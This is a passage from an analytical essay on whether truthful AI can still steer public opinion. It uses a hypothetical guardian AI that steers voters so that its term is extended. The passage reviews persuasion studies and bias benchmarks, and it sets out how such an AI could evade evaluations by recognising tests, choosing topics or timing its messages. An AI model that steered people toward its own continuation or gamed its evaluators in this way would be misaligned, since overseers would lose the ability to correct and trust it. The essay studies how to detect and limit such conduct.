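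The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The AI led these coached debaters by 4.1 points. Finally, they limited the AI to human speed and length. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, but now it took about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

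The limit removed only the AI's advantage over experts. The slowed AI still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, as much as the coached debaters did. It both wrote less and answered more slowly, so the experiment does not show which change mattered.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. The difference suggests that inaccurate claims help a persuader too, and a truth rule would take those away. A rough calculation shows how much that might cost. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. If *k* points is the gain for each unit of the natural logarithm, the fall of 4.2 points when the researchers slowed the AI gives:

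*k* = 4.2 / ln(37/12) ≈ 3.7

Suppose a fifth of the AI's 37 claims were false, and it dropped them without replacing them. It would have about 30 left and would lose 3.7 × ln(37/30), or about 0.8 points, out of a total effect of about 14. This assumes that the number of claims causes the persuasion, which the study does not prove, and that true and false claims count equally.

The experiments in *Just the Facts* are compatible with the result about speed and length, though they seem to contradict it. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told their chatbot to be as brief as possible, it wrote half as many words and persuaded people at least as well as before. But the number of claims fell only from 26 to 18, because the chatbot kept most of its evidence and cut friendly remarks instead. By the calculation above, that drop would reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points, and the study could reliably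 detect only differences of 6 or 7. Together, the two results suggest that a word limit does little to weaken a persuader until it forces the persuader to cut arguments.

Much of the persuasion had worn off when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. A guardian AI could try to sustain the effect through repeated conversations over years, but nobody has yet tested whether that would work.

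### An experiment on open questions

A direct test of the inference would compare three kinds of question in the same experiment: factual claims that are false, policy questions with mixed evidence, and value questions like the handover vote, for which everyone reads and accepts the same facts before the conversation starts. Judges with opposed views would first check that the value questions were open.

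The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one side of the argument and to one of three rules for the AI:

- it may say anything
- it may make no false statements
- it may create no false impressions

Researchers would hold the number of claims constant, since a truthful AI might otherwise persuade less just because it made fewer claims. Human fact-checkers would confirm that each rule had changed what the AI said, because the instruction to fabricate barely changed it. The main results would include conversations in which the AI changed sides, and a separate estimate would cover only those in which it argued as instructed.

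For each kind of question, the researchers would divide the swing under a truth rule by the swing without one. For conspiracy theories, this ratio was a little under two thirds. If a truth rule weakens persuasion less on open questions, the ratio for value questions should be closer to one, and a rule against false impressions should lower it much less for value questions than for false factual claims. A ratio of two thirds or less for value questions would be strong evidence against the inference. It would suggest that advocates on open questions also rely heavily on falsehoods, perhaps because the true considerations are too familiar to change anyone's mind.

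If answers vary as much as they did in the conspiracy experiments, the study would need about a thousand people per kind of question to detect a loss of a third of the swing under one truth rule. It would need nearer ten thousand to show that the loss is below a tenth. Before and after the conversation, the researchers should also ask people how much extra risk they would accept to end their dependence on a guardian. This would show whether the AI had changed the weight people gave to safety or only their vote.

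### What a truth rule buys

Listeners are poor at protecting themselves from false claims, so an effective truth rule is valuable. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people whether their conversation partner had lied or made things up. Their answers barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05).

An AI's record helps people judge whether to trust it only if they can see that record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI that was always right or always wrong. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people learned to follow the AI that was always right 67 per cent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded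 them 48 per cent of the time and the one that was always right 38 per cent. Voters would get some feedback on the guardian's forecasts, but none on its advice about how much safety is worth.

On factual questions, a truth rule protects listeners from falsehoods in a way they cannot protect themselves. Even a simple instruction to be truthful greatly weakened an AI's case for mostly false theories but not its case against them, so a guardian under such a rule should still be able to warn people effectively. If it lies anyway, a quick correction can probably undo most of the damage.

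In the handover vote, then, the rule would do most against false claims like the guardian's statement that human agencies had noticed none of the forty pathogen plots. The guardian's accurate speech for safety contains no false claims to remove, and none of these experiments gives reason to expect the rule to make that speech less persuasive.

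## Telling truthful steering from truthful advice

Voters who check the guardian's speech for accuracy still won't know whether it is advising them or steering them. Suppose an adviser and a campaigner both say that the risk of a global catastrophe triples if the guardian leaves on time. The adviser says so because voters would want to know it before deciding, and the campaigner because she wants the guardian to stay. A fact-checker will pass both statements. The difference is that if both had wanted the guardian to leave, the adviser would still have mentioned the risk, while the campaigner would have talked about self-government.

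Checking a whole speech catches more than checking it line by line. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that one-sided framing or selective evidence can bias an answer "even when individual facts are correct", and *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to search entire responses for paltering and vague "weasel words". But even a one-sided speech can be honest advice, if the speaker would have given it regardless of her goals. Testing this requires a comparison, so evaluators can change the speaker's goal, ask for the opposite case, or look for a pattern over many questions.

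### Keeping the facts fixed and changing the goal

*JANUS*, a benchmark from June 2026, measures how AI models present a fixed set of facts when given a goal. Each of its 160 scenarios, drawn from eight fields including finance, health care and public policy, involves a person facing a decision. The model receives six facts, three that favour the option an institution wants the person to choose and three that count against it. It then writes two short summaries from the same facts, listed in the same shuffled order. It writes one under neutral instructions and the other after being given a role and a goal, such as working for a health plan that wants more families to enrol, though the instructions never ask it to mislead anyone.

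AI judges then score both summaries on five measures and subtract the neutral summary's score from the other's. The table gives the average change for 12 configurations of eight models, four of which were tested both with and without extended reasoning.

| Measure | A positive change means that the model, once it has a goal, | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | mentions favourable facts more often than adverse ones | 0.006 |
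| Emphasis | gives favourable facts a larger share of the text | 0.056 |
| Ordering | puts favourable facts earlier | 0.106 |
| Specificity | leaves out more of the numbers | 0.016 |
| Framing | words the facts in a way that suits the goal | 0.202 |

Selection is the easiest to work out by hand. The score for one summary is:

selection = (favourable facts mentioned / 3) − (adverse facts mentioned / 3)

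Suppose the guardian has three facts in favour of extending its term: the risk is lower if it stays, it stopped forty pathogen plots last year, and human agencies failed their last two drills. Three facts count against extending it: the agencies had already found thirty-eight of those plots, they will lose more competence if the guardian stays, and the treaty promised a handover on this date. A neutral summary with all six facts scores 3/3 − 3/3 = 0. A campaign version with all three favourable facts but only the treaty against scores 3/3 − 1/3, a change of about 0.67 from the neutral summary.

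The real models came nowhere near that. Even with a goal, they mentioned 98.9 per cent of the favourable facts and 98.5 per cent of the adverse ones, but the order and wording changed. Pairing each of the three favourable facts with each of the three adverse ones gives nine pairs, and in an average summary the favourable fact moved ahead in about one of them. About one fact in five went from neutral wording to wording that suited the goal. The change in wording was statistically significant in all 12 configurations, and the change in order was significant in 11.

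In one scenario, a family is considering an insurance plan with an out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900 a year. Both summaries included all six facts, but the one written with a goal called the maximum "just $8,900" and presented the lack of cover outside the plan's network, except in emergencies, as a "safety net". It also claimed that this restriction keeps premiums low, which none of the six facts supported. A truth-only rule would forbid the claim about premiums but allow the word "just".

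More capable models were not reliably more neutral. DeepSeek v4 had the highest average distortion when it used extended reasoning, while the largest Qwen model became slightly more neutral with it. Distortion was strongest in media, workplace and financial scenarios and close to zero for most models in legal ones, perhaps because legal writing tends to be more precise.

A high score does not prove that a summary misleads anyone. Two people compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which had been written with a goal. They judged that the goal-driven summary gave a better impression than the facts warranted 56 per cent of the time for the 25 pairs with the highest scores, and 14 per cent of the time for the 25 with the lowest.

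The hard part of testing a guardian is finding a neutral version to compare it with. *JANUS* gets a neutral version by leaving the goal out of the instructions, but evaluators cannot remove a guardian's own preferences that way. If the guardian wants to stay and always gives the tripled risk the most space, both of its summaries will lean the same way, and subtracting one from the other will cancel the lean.

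Evaluators could ask people or another AI to write the neutral version, but on a value question no version is neutral by everyone's standards. Any version has to put one fact first, and giving both sides equal space is unfair if one side has better evidence. The five measures also would not cover the clause "if you care most about safety", because it is not one of the six facts. Evaluators could add such clauses to the list of things to count, but they would then have to decide which values to include.

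### Asking for the opposite case

Another test is to ask the guardian for the best case for ending its term and see whether it argues as well as it did for the extension. AI developers already run similar tests on political questions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair takes opposing points of view, such as Democratic and Republican views of health care policy. An AI grader checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. The grader also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses to help.

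Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97 per cent of the time, Grok 4 96 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 per cent, GPT-5 89 per cent and Llama 4 66 per cent. The models ran with different settings, which can affect the scores. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned the other side most often, but only in 46 per cent of its answers, so a model could be even-handed without mentioning it.

Newer models are more even-handed. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 98.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, against 94.9 per cent for its predecessor. Most of the gain came from requests to convince the user of a position and to write funny stories that argue for one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also calls that model slightly more even-handed than its predecessor.

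The AI-run news site The Stochastic Parrot reports the latest even-handedness score, 99 per cent for the Claude 5.5 models, in its editorial *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site also ran a small test, in which two of the Claude models passed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, depending on the judge. That is too few pairs to confirm or contradict the 99 per cent score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in seven of ten attempts and the Democratic version in one of ten.

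OpenAI's evaluators instead wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. An AI grader checked the answers for five kinds of bias, including personal political opinions and "asymmetric coverage", where an answer leaves out or plays down a legitimate view. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on angry ones, and angry liberal questions affected the answers most. On a bias scale from 0 to 1, two older models had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than earlier ones. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

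This method is good at catching a model that tells people what they want to hear. A guardian that aimed to stay would instead favour the extension whoever was asking. Only the grader's judgement of coverage would reveal that bias, and the grader needs a standard of fair coverage to judge by.

People do not fully agree on such a standard. In an exercise similar to Anthropic's, human raters agreed only 85 per cent of the time. AI graders agreed with each other on 92 to 94 per cent of pairs, but they may share blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

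An AI grader might not notice if a superhuman guardian made one speech slightly weaker than the other. Evaluators could instead measure how much each speech changes people's opinions. If those changes have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, about 2,500 listeners per speech would be enough to detect an average difference of 2 points. A difference would not prove that the guardian was holding back, because one side may simply have a more persuasive case. To check this, skilled human advocates could argue both sides to similar audiences. If their two speeches worked equally well and the guardian's did not, there would be reason to suspect that the guardian had weakened one of its speeches.

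An average score is also weak evidence about any single question. A score of 98.3 per cent still leaves about 23 uneven pairs out of 1,350. If a guardian wants to stay, the handover might well be one of the questions it treats unevenly.

The larger weakness is that evaluators choose the questions. A guardian that writes excellent speeches for both sides on request can still broadcast only one, just as a lawyer who could argue either side argues only for her client. The guardian can also steer by choosing topics. It might answer every question about self-government fairly but never raise the subject, while publishing an accurate report on pathogens every few months. Because the effects of persuasion fade, it could publish the last report in the week before the vote.

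Most influence may come through such everyday channels. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.5 per cent of the American ones mentioned elections or voting, roughly fifty times as many as asked for advice on how to vote. People more often asked where candidates stood on an issue, and a test of persuasive essays does not cover answers to such questions.

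### Counting which way opinion moves

Evaluators can also ignore what the guardian says and look at what happens afterwards. Suppose they list 40 open questions on which its preference is known, and survey people before and after it speaks about each one. Opinion moves towards the guardian's preference on 28 of them. If each question were equally likely to go either way, the probability of 28 or more would be:

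*P*(28 or more) = [C(40, 28) + C(40, 29) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2^40 ≈ 0.0083

Here C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 40. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 0.8 per cent of the time, though that figure depends on several assumptions. The test needs no neutral summary or grader, and it would detect the effects of topic and timing as well as wording.

The questions have to be independent. If they formed ten groups of four, and opinion within each group always moved together, 28 out of 40 would amount to seven groups out of ten. Chance produces seven or more about 17 per cent of the time. Many questions about a guardian would be linked this way, because someone who becomes more worried about pandemics will probably change her mind about surveillance, laboratory rules and the handover.

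Evaluators also have to know the guardian's preference before they look at the results. If they test ten unrelated guesses about what it wants, the chance that at least one fits 28 or more questions rises to about 8 per cent. Working out the preference from the guardian's speeches is risky too, because a fair adviser that made the better case on each question, and persuaded people, would appear to have wanted every result it got. A guardian can also hide what it wants, or want something that isn't on any ballot, such as for people to keep asking its advice.

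Finally, the test assumes that nothing else pushes opinion towards the guardian's side. After a severe flu season, for example, people might become more cautious even if the guardian said nothing. If opinion would have moved its way on 60 per cent of the questions anyway, a count of 28 or more would occur about 13 per cent of the time. The test can also miss real steering. If the questions would otherwise have split evenly and the guardian's speeches tipped 60 per cent of them its way, the count would still reach 28 only about 13 per cent of the time.

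The most important rival explanation is that people are responding to good reasons. A guardian that is usually right will tend to prefer options with strong evidence behind them, and the public may come to prefer them because of the same evidence. To separate this from the guardian's influence, evaluators could take 80 questions and have the guardian speak about a random 40. Suppose opinion moves towards its preference on 28 of those 40, and on 20 of the 40 where it stays silent. Flu seasons and good reasons that people find for themselves should affect both groups similarly, so the gap would suggest that the guardian's speeches moved opinion. The evidence is weaker than it was, though, since chance would produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time. With twice as many questions and the same proportions, this would fall below 1 per cent.

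The speeches might still have worked by giving people good reasons they had not thought of. But if the evaluators are right that the questions are open, there are good reasons on more than one side, and an adviser with no preference should not keep moving people towards the same side. A guardian that sincerely puts safety first would also fail this test. It should fail if the test is meant to detect whether its preferences are shaping public opinion, but failing does not show that it acted in bad faith.

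### When the guardian recognises the test

A superhuman guardian would probably know when somebody was testing it. Anthropic has published its pairs of requests for others to use, and short mirrored requests are easy to recognise anyway. The guardian could answer those with perfect balance and still give voters one-sided answers.

Evaluators can respond by grading real conversations. OpenAI applied its method to a sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of answers showed signs of political bias, partly because people seldom ask politically slanted questions. But real conversations do not come in mirrored pairs, so evaluators would have to find voters with opposite views who had asked nearly the same thing. Even then, a guardian that talked to each voter differently could give innocent reasons for many of the differences.

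Counting changes of opinion is harder to cheat, because to get a good result a guardian has to stop consistently moving people toward its own view. But it can do that only on the questions it hardly cares about. If it stays out of 39 minor disputes and puts all its effort into the handover, it will score about 20 out of 40, which is the expected score for an honest adviser. The handover vote happens only once, so there is no series of similar votes to count.

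For that vote, evaluators could delay the guardian's speech in randomly chosen regions and compare opinion there with opinion elsewhere. They would learn how much the speech changed people's opinions, but not whether the guardian would have given the same speech if it had wanted to leave.

### Whether explaining can be separated from manipulating

Stuart Armstrong has argued that no test can separate explanation from manipulation without assuming something about values. An explanation seems to differ from manipulation in that it leaves people with a better understanding of the situation, but somebody has to decide what counts as better. An AI rewarded for producing that understanding would be trying to put people into a particular state of mind, as a manipulator does.

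A LessWrong commenter replied that this would make every good teacher a manipulator, and that teachers measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination. He thought people could draw the distinction, but only by using some of their own values. He added that greater understanding tends to change values too, for example by making people more individualist and less respectful of tradition. He welcomed those changes, but could see why others would object.

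The reply about teachers works better for questions of fact than for questions of value. A teacher can check whether a pupil understands fractions by setting problems with known answers. Evaluators could likewise ask voters what the forecast risk is with and without the guardian, and mark down any speech that left them with the wrong numbers. They cannot test voters this way on how much safety is worth, because that question has no known answer.

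Another commenter hoped for a way of sharing the truth that does not depend on the speaker's values. An AI could estimate what a listener believes and wants, then tell her whatever would be most useful by her own standards. Others objected that nobody can learn everything, so some values have to determine which truths a person hears. That is correct, but those values can be the listener's. Suppose a voter would accept up to 2.5 percentage points of extra risk to end her dependence on the guardian, and believes that the handover adds 2. She would change her vote if she learned that it really adds 3, but not if she learned that it adds 2.2. An adviser following this rule would make sure to tell her if the true figure were 3, whichever outcome the adviser preferred.

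Evaluators can use the rule to judge factual advice, but it stops working if a speech changes how much risk the listener would accept. Everyone already has the forecasts for the handover, so changing how much risk people would accept is the main way left to influence them.

A third suggestion comes from computer security, where a list of what is allowed is usually safer than a list of what is forbidden. Designers could define explanation and permit nothing else, rather than try to define every improper kind of manipulation. This would avoid the endless patching that makes prohibitions unreliable. Armstrong thought explanation could be defined, but wasn't confident that anyone could define manipulation-free explanation. The guardian's speech for safety and its speech for self-government would both count as explanations under most definitions, so a guardian limited to explanation could still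 choose which one to give.

Armstrong's argument does not make the tests useless, because the values they rely on need not come from the guardian or from a single group of evaluators. Supporters and opponents of the extension could try to write a summary that both accept as fair, and evaluators could then compare the guardian's speeches with it. The two sides would have to agree on what a voter should hear before deciding, but not on how much safety is worth. Where they cannot agree, evaluators have no shared standard for judging the speeches. For example, if supporters insist on opening with the tripled risk and opponents insist on opening with the treaty's promise, evaluators can't count either opening against the guardian.

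## Choosing what to add to a truth-only rule

Evaluators will sometimes fail to tell whether the guardian is steering voters, so drafters have reason to limit what steering can achieve. Additions to the truth-only rule can restrict the guardian's speech, change who responds to it, or change how people vote.

### Silence on value questions

The simplest addition lets the guardian report facts and forecasts, such as the agreed forecasts of catastrophe risk, but forbids it from discussing how much they matter. This rules out both the speech for safety and the speech for self-government, because each includes a clause about what voters care about most.

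The guardian could still steer by choosing which facts to report and when, unless the drafters fixed the topics and dates of its reports in advance.

The silence also has to be compulsory. OpenAI lists refusing to engage with controversial topics as one way an assistant could steer people, along with concealing facts and selective emphasis. A guardian that could choose when to stay silent might discuss other value questions freely but refuse to discuss self-government.

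Forcing the guardian to stay silent deprives people of help. A voter who could not decide how to weigh safety against self-government might want to talk it over with the guardian, the best-informed adviser in the world, but it would have to turn her away. Too broad a ban could even protect factual mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented a first draft that included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In one example, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and OpenAI wanted the model to state the scientific consensus once and then say that it was not there to persuade him. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) announced a version that instead tells models not to steer people in pursuit of an agenda, while still answering politically sensitive questions.

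### The best case for every serious position

The drafters could instead require the guardian to argue for every serious position as well as it can. Someone who heard the case for safety would then also hear the case for self-government, and could no longer conclude that there was no good argument for ending the guardian's term.

Somebody has to decide which positions are serious and how much space each one gets. OpenAI wants its models to give the strongest arguments for each position, and to give each position space according to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. This is sensible for a chatbot that answers questions about tax, but a guardian that has talked to the public for decades has helped shape what people accept. If its arguments for safety win more supporters this year, they get more space next year. Giving every position equal space avoids that loop,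 but a position with three supporters then gets as much space as one with three billion. The drafters could ask a human panel to set the shares before each campaign.

Even a balanced answer has to put one option first. When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, OpenAI's recommended answer gives each option a paragraph and starts with the shelter. Comments on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* called "both sides" balance crude and suggested advice of the form "if X is what you value then do Y". The guardian could offer one such sentence for every value on the ballot, but voters would still read one of them first.

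Enforcing balance could be intrusive, because inspectors would have to read private conversations to check that the guardian was fair in them. Tech Policy Press' *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* warns that auditing chats with personal assistants for diversity of perspectives would raise "massive privacy challenges", because people tell assistants things they would otherwise keep to themselves. Keeping the guardian's campaign entirely public would avoid this problem but would leave individual voters' questions unanswered.

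### Neutrality rules in force

AI developers and the American government already apply similar rules to today's models. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic compares the model to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people with opposed convictions. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If asked for its opinion, it may say that it has one but decline to share it. It should also be willing to argue for positions it rejects, in terms their supporters would recognise. Anthropic applies this reticence mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

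OpenAI's rule is similar, though users and developers can change the default to suit their viewpoints. OpenAI's release notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no change to the neutrality rules.

The American rules come from an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, and they cover language models that federal agencies buy. The order sets out two "unbiased AI principles". Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan, and developers may not deliberately build in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing policies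 by March 2026.

The second principle would be unnecessary if truthful models were always neutral. But neutrality is hard to define, since the order's own example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion", and people who support such programmes would not call that choice neutral. The philosopher Robin McKenna expects similar disputes about any rule for persuasive AI. McKenna argues in *Sophistry on Steroids* that people could agree that an AI should use true premises and present a fair balance of arguments, and still disagree about whether a particular AI does. In McKenna's example, health officials use chatbots to encourage vaccination, and people who doubt the vaccine come to distrust the chatbots as well.

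### Whether silence and balance steer people too

A critic can object that these additions do not remove influence at all. An article from Bocconi University points out that AI assistants choose what to show people, in what order, and how to structure the options, and nobody can present information without making these choices. Silence helps whichever side would win without the guardian's arguments. Balance may help the partial handback, because a voter who hears two good opposing cases may well look for a compromise. Both rules can also keep voters from getting good advice. If the guardian has worked out that voters are about to make a terrible mistake, it cannot tell them so under the silence rule, and under the balance rule it must argue for the mistake as well as against it.

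The critic is right that every presentation influences people, but the argument from open questions is about a guardian whose preference controls the outcome, and a presentation can influence people without giving the guardian that control. Suppose the case people hear first gains a few points. If the guardian picks the order, those points go to the side it prefers. If a lottery picks the order for each voter, the order affects each voter just as much, but the two sides share the points almost equally, whatever the guardian wants.

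The objection that people lose good advice is harder to answer, and the reply depends on whether the question is open. If it is open, the guardian has no uniquely correct answer to withhold, but its silence may still hide considerations that voters would want to know about. Requiring it to present the best case for each side gives voters these considerations. If the question has an answer that only the guardian can see, both rules make people worse off whenever the guardian is right and honest. The drafters accept that loss because voters cannot tell such a guardian from one that is mistaken or wants to stay. The drafters can reduce the loss by exempting questions that nearly everyone agrees on, so that the guardian may still say that genocide is wrong.

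### Declaring what is open and what the guardian wants

A duty of disclosure would require the guardian to say that the facts don't settle the handover question and that it would prefer an extension. Voters who know what the guardian wants can draw conclusions from what it leaves out, and they would be less likely to take its argument for safety as the verdict of an impartial expert.

Disclosure does not make people discount advice by the right amount. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some of the advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not correct enough, so the estimates became worse. A guardian might not exaggerate as human advisers do, but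 people could still discount its advice by the wrong amount.

Announcing a preference can also persuade. In the laptop experiment, a recommendation with no reasons persuaded people about as much as one with good reasons. Many voters might treat "I would prefer an extension" as a recommendation, though it is not quite one. The American principles have a similar weakness, because they let a developer build in an ideological judgement as long as users can readily see it.

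The other half of the duty gives the guardian a new power if it may classify questions itself, because it can call those it expects to lose "open" and those it expects to win "settled". People with opposed views should therefore classify the questions before the guardian says anything about the subject.

### Fewer and shorter conversations

Limits on quantity don't restrict what the guardian may argue. In the basic income experiment, an open conversation raised support by 21 percentage points among the people who had it. With the same effect, a guardian that may talk to only a tenth of voters would raise overall support by about 2 points. It could gain more by choosing the people who are easiest to persuade, so a lottery should decide whom it talks to. The limit would also have to cover broadcasts and written messages.

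Limiting the length of conversations helps less. When researchers held an AI to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over expert debaters but still changed people's minds. A length limit can therefore make the guardian only as persuasive as a good human campaigner, so the limit is most useful when good human campaigners are arguing against the guardian.

A limit on conversations hurts voters who want to learn more. The drafters would also need an exception for emergencies, because a guardian that has reached its limit must still be able to warn people about a new pathogen. If the guardian decides for itself what counts as an emergency, it could declare one in the last week of the campaign to get around the limit. A human agency could decide instead, if it could act within minutes.

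### Competition between persuaders

Voters could also hear from somebody who wants the opposite result. The prosecutor who designed his own investigation faced no defence lawyer. He left the judge with 60 suspects, half of them guilty, which was just enough for her to convict. Suppose a defence lawyer can order more tests. He chooses one that identifies two of the guilty suspects and nobody else. Only 28 of the other 58 are guilty, about 48 per cent, so the judge acquits all 58. The prosecutor can respond with a test that clears two of the innocent. The remaining 56 are then exactly half guilty, and she convicts them. As long as some doubt remains, one side or the other can gain by adding evidence, so the only stable result is that the judge learns who is guilty.

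*Competition in Persuasion*, a working paper Gentzkow and Kamenica first circulated in 2011, proves a general version of this. A speaker can add to what others reveal but can't take it away, so an outcome is stable only if no speaker would gain by revealing more. The speakers together reveal everything when their aims are exactly opposed and their gains from changing the listener's belief are uneven enough, as they are when she convicts only if her belief in guilt passes a threshold.

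The proof assumes that anyone can investigate anything at no cost, including whatever the other side has investigated. Without such assumptions, competition may help or hurt the listener. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, identify the condition under which competing speakers never reveal less than they would if they colluded, whatever each of them wants. Roughly, each speaker must be able to produce alone any fuller disclosure that all of them could produce together. If the speakers can only run investigations that are independent of each other, adding another speaker can leave the listener with less information. Even when every speaker can investigate anything, competing speakers sometimes fail to coordinate, which leaves the listener worse off.

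Some experimental evidence supports the optimistic side. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) compared a single persuader with two who revealed information publicly in turn, and found that the pair revealed more in total. Gentzkow and Kamenica also cite Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, who showed that when gathering evidence takes effort, hiring two advocates with opposed interests works better than hiring one unbiased investigator.

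An opponent with access to the guardian's records would therefore be valuable. It would tell voters that human agencies had already found thirty-eight of the forty pathogen plots, and it could demand a fairer drill. But in the handover vote everybody already accepts the forecasts, so the campaign starts from full disclosure. An opponent who argues about values adds no evidence about the risk. It tries to raise the weight voters give to self-government after the guardian has raised the weight they give to safety, and the theory doesn't predict how they will finally weigh the two.

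### Debates and competing frames

AI debate has the same limit. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. Two AIs defend different answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a human judge picks the winner. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. An honest debater can point to one false step in the other's argument. The debaters then argue about that step, then about one part of it, until they reach a claim that the judge can check herself.

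In an early test of debate, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. With six pixels, the judge was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent when the six pixels were random. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. People answered with 88 per cent accuracy after following a debate between AIs that had read the story, and 60 per cent without help. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing from two opposed AI advisers than after hearing from one.

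All these questions had right answers. A debate about the handover would narrow from the extension to the two percentage points of risk, and then to whether those points outweigh twenty more years of dependence. At that point the judge would have nothing to check and would have to decide for herself. Both debaters could get that far without saying anything false, so the more persuasive one would probably win.

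In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed people arguments about a proposal to limit a city's growth. Supporters wanted to preserve open space, and opponents warned of the economic costs. Either argument changed people's opinions when they heard it alone. When they heard both together, their opinions stayed close to what they would have been without hearing either. A weak argument had little effect against a strong one, even when repeated. The researchers counted an argument as strong if people found it convincing, whether or not it was sound. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman separated the opposing messages by days or weeks, and most people gave more weight to the one they had heard last.

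These results suggest that voters should hear an opposing adviser at the same time as the guardian, and that the adviser has to be nearly as persuasive. When support for the extension started at 45 per cent and the guardian talked to everyone, support rose by about 11.6 points. To hold it to 50 per cent, opponents who also talk to everyone have to win back about 6.6 points from the extension's original supporters, which means being about 70 per cent as persuasive as the guardian. Human campaigners might not manage that against a superhuman speaker, and an AI that could manage it might be the kind of rival that the guardian has a mandate to prevent.

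### Who supplies the arguments

Several advisers may not be independent of one another. McKenna compares persuasive AI to the Sophists, whose critics saw them as "arguers for hire" who would help a client argue for anything. McKenna does not think it irrational to be persuaded by such arguments. Most disputes have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all. People therefore rely on what McKenna calls a marketplace of arguments, supplied by friends, the media, universities and think tanks, and hope it gives them a representative sample.

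McKenna worried that a few companies could dominate this market, because they can produce huge numbers of arguments in minutes and almost nobody else can afford to build a leading AI. Even with good intentions, they would determine which arguments people heard most. This could happen even if AI were no more persuasive than a person, and McKenna doubted it would ever be much more persuasive. Later experiments in which AI beat professional canvassers and champion debaters make the worry more pressing.

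With a guardian, the supply could be even more concentrated. If the guardian ran the other advisers' data centres or helped to train those advisers, all five might give voters versions of its outlook. The advisers could also share a leaning by accident if their developers used similar data and methods. People who oppose the extension should therefore choose and fund the adviser that argues their side, and train it on computers that the guardian does not control.

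McKenna also considers whether people might, in the long term, lose the ability to construct and judge arguments themselves if AIs supply every argument ready-made. Here McKenna draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought that people who know only their own side of a case know little even of that. McKenna finds this worry alarmist without a step-by-step account of how the loss would happen, but it would be most likely to happen with a guardian that spent decades making the best case for everybody.

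### A ban on choosing arguments for their effect

The additions so far address the results of the guardian's choice among truthful arguments. The drafters could also try to govern the choice itself by forbidding the guardian to select an argument because of the outcome it would produce. OpenAI similarly forbids its models to try to steer a user in pursuit of their own agenda, "either directly or indirectly". A guardian that obeyed this ban would give voters the same speech whether it wanted to stay or to leave.

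The ban needs careful wording. If it covered effects on understanding, the guardian couldn't explain anything clearly. But a ban that covered only effects on the vote would still allow a guardian to favour safety out of habit. If its training had taught it to mention catastrophes first, it might do so without considering the result.

The ban is also the hardest addition to enforce, because it concerns the guardian's reasons, which the available tests for steering cannot reliably reveal. The drafters could make some violations harder by keeping polls and voters' personal data away from the part of the system that writes speeches, though a superhuman guardian could probably guess much of that information.

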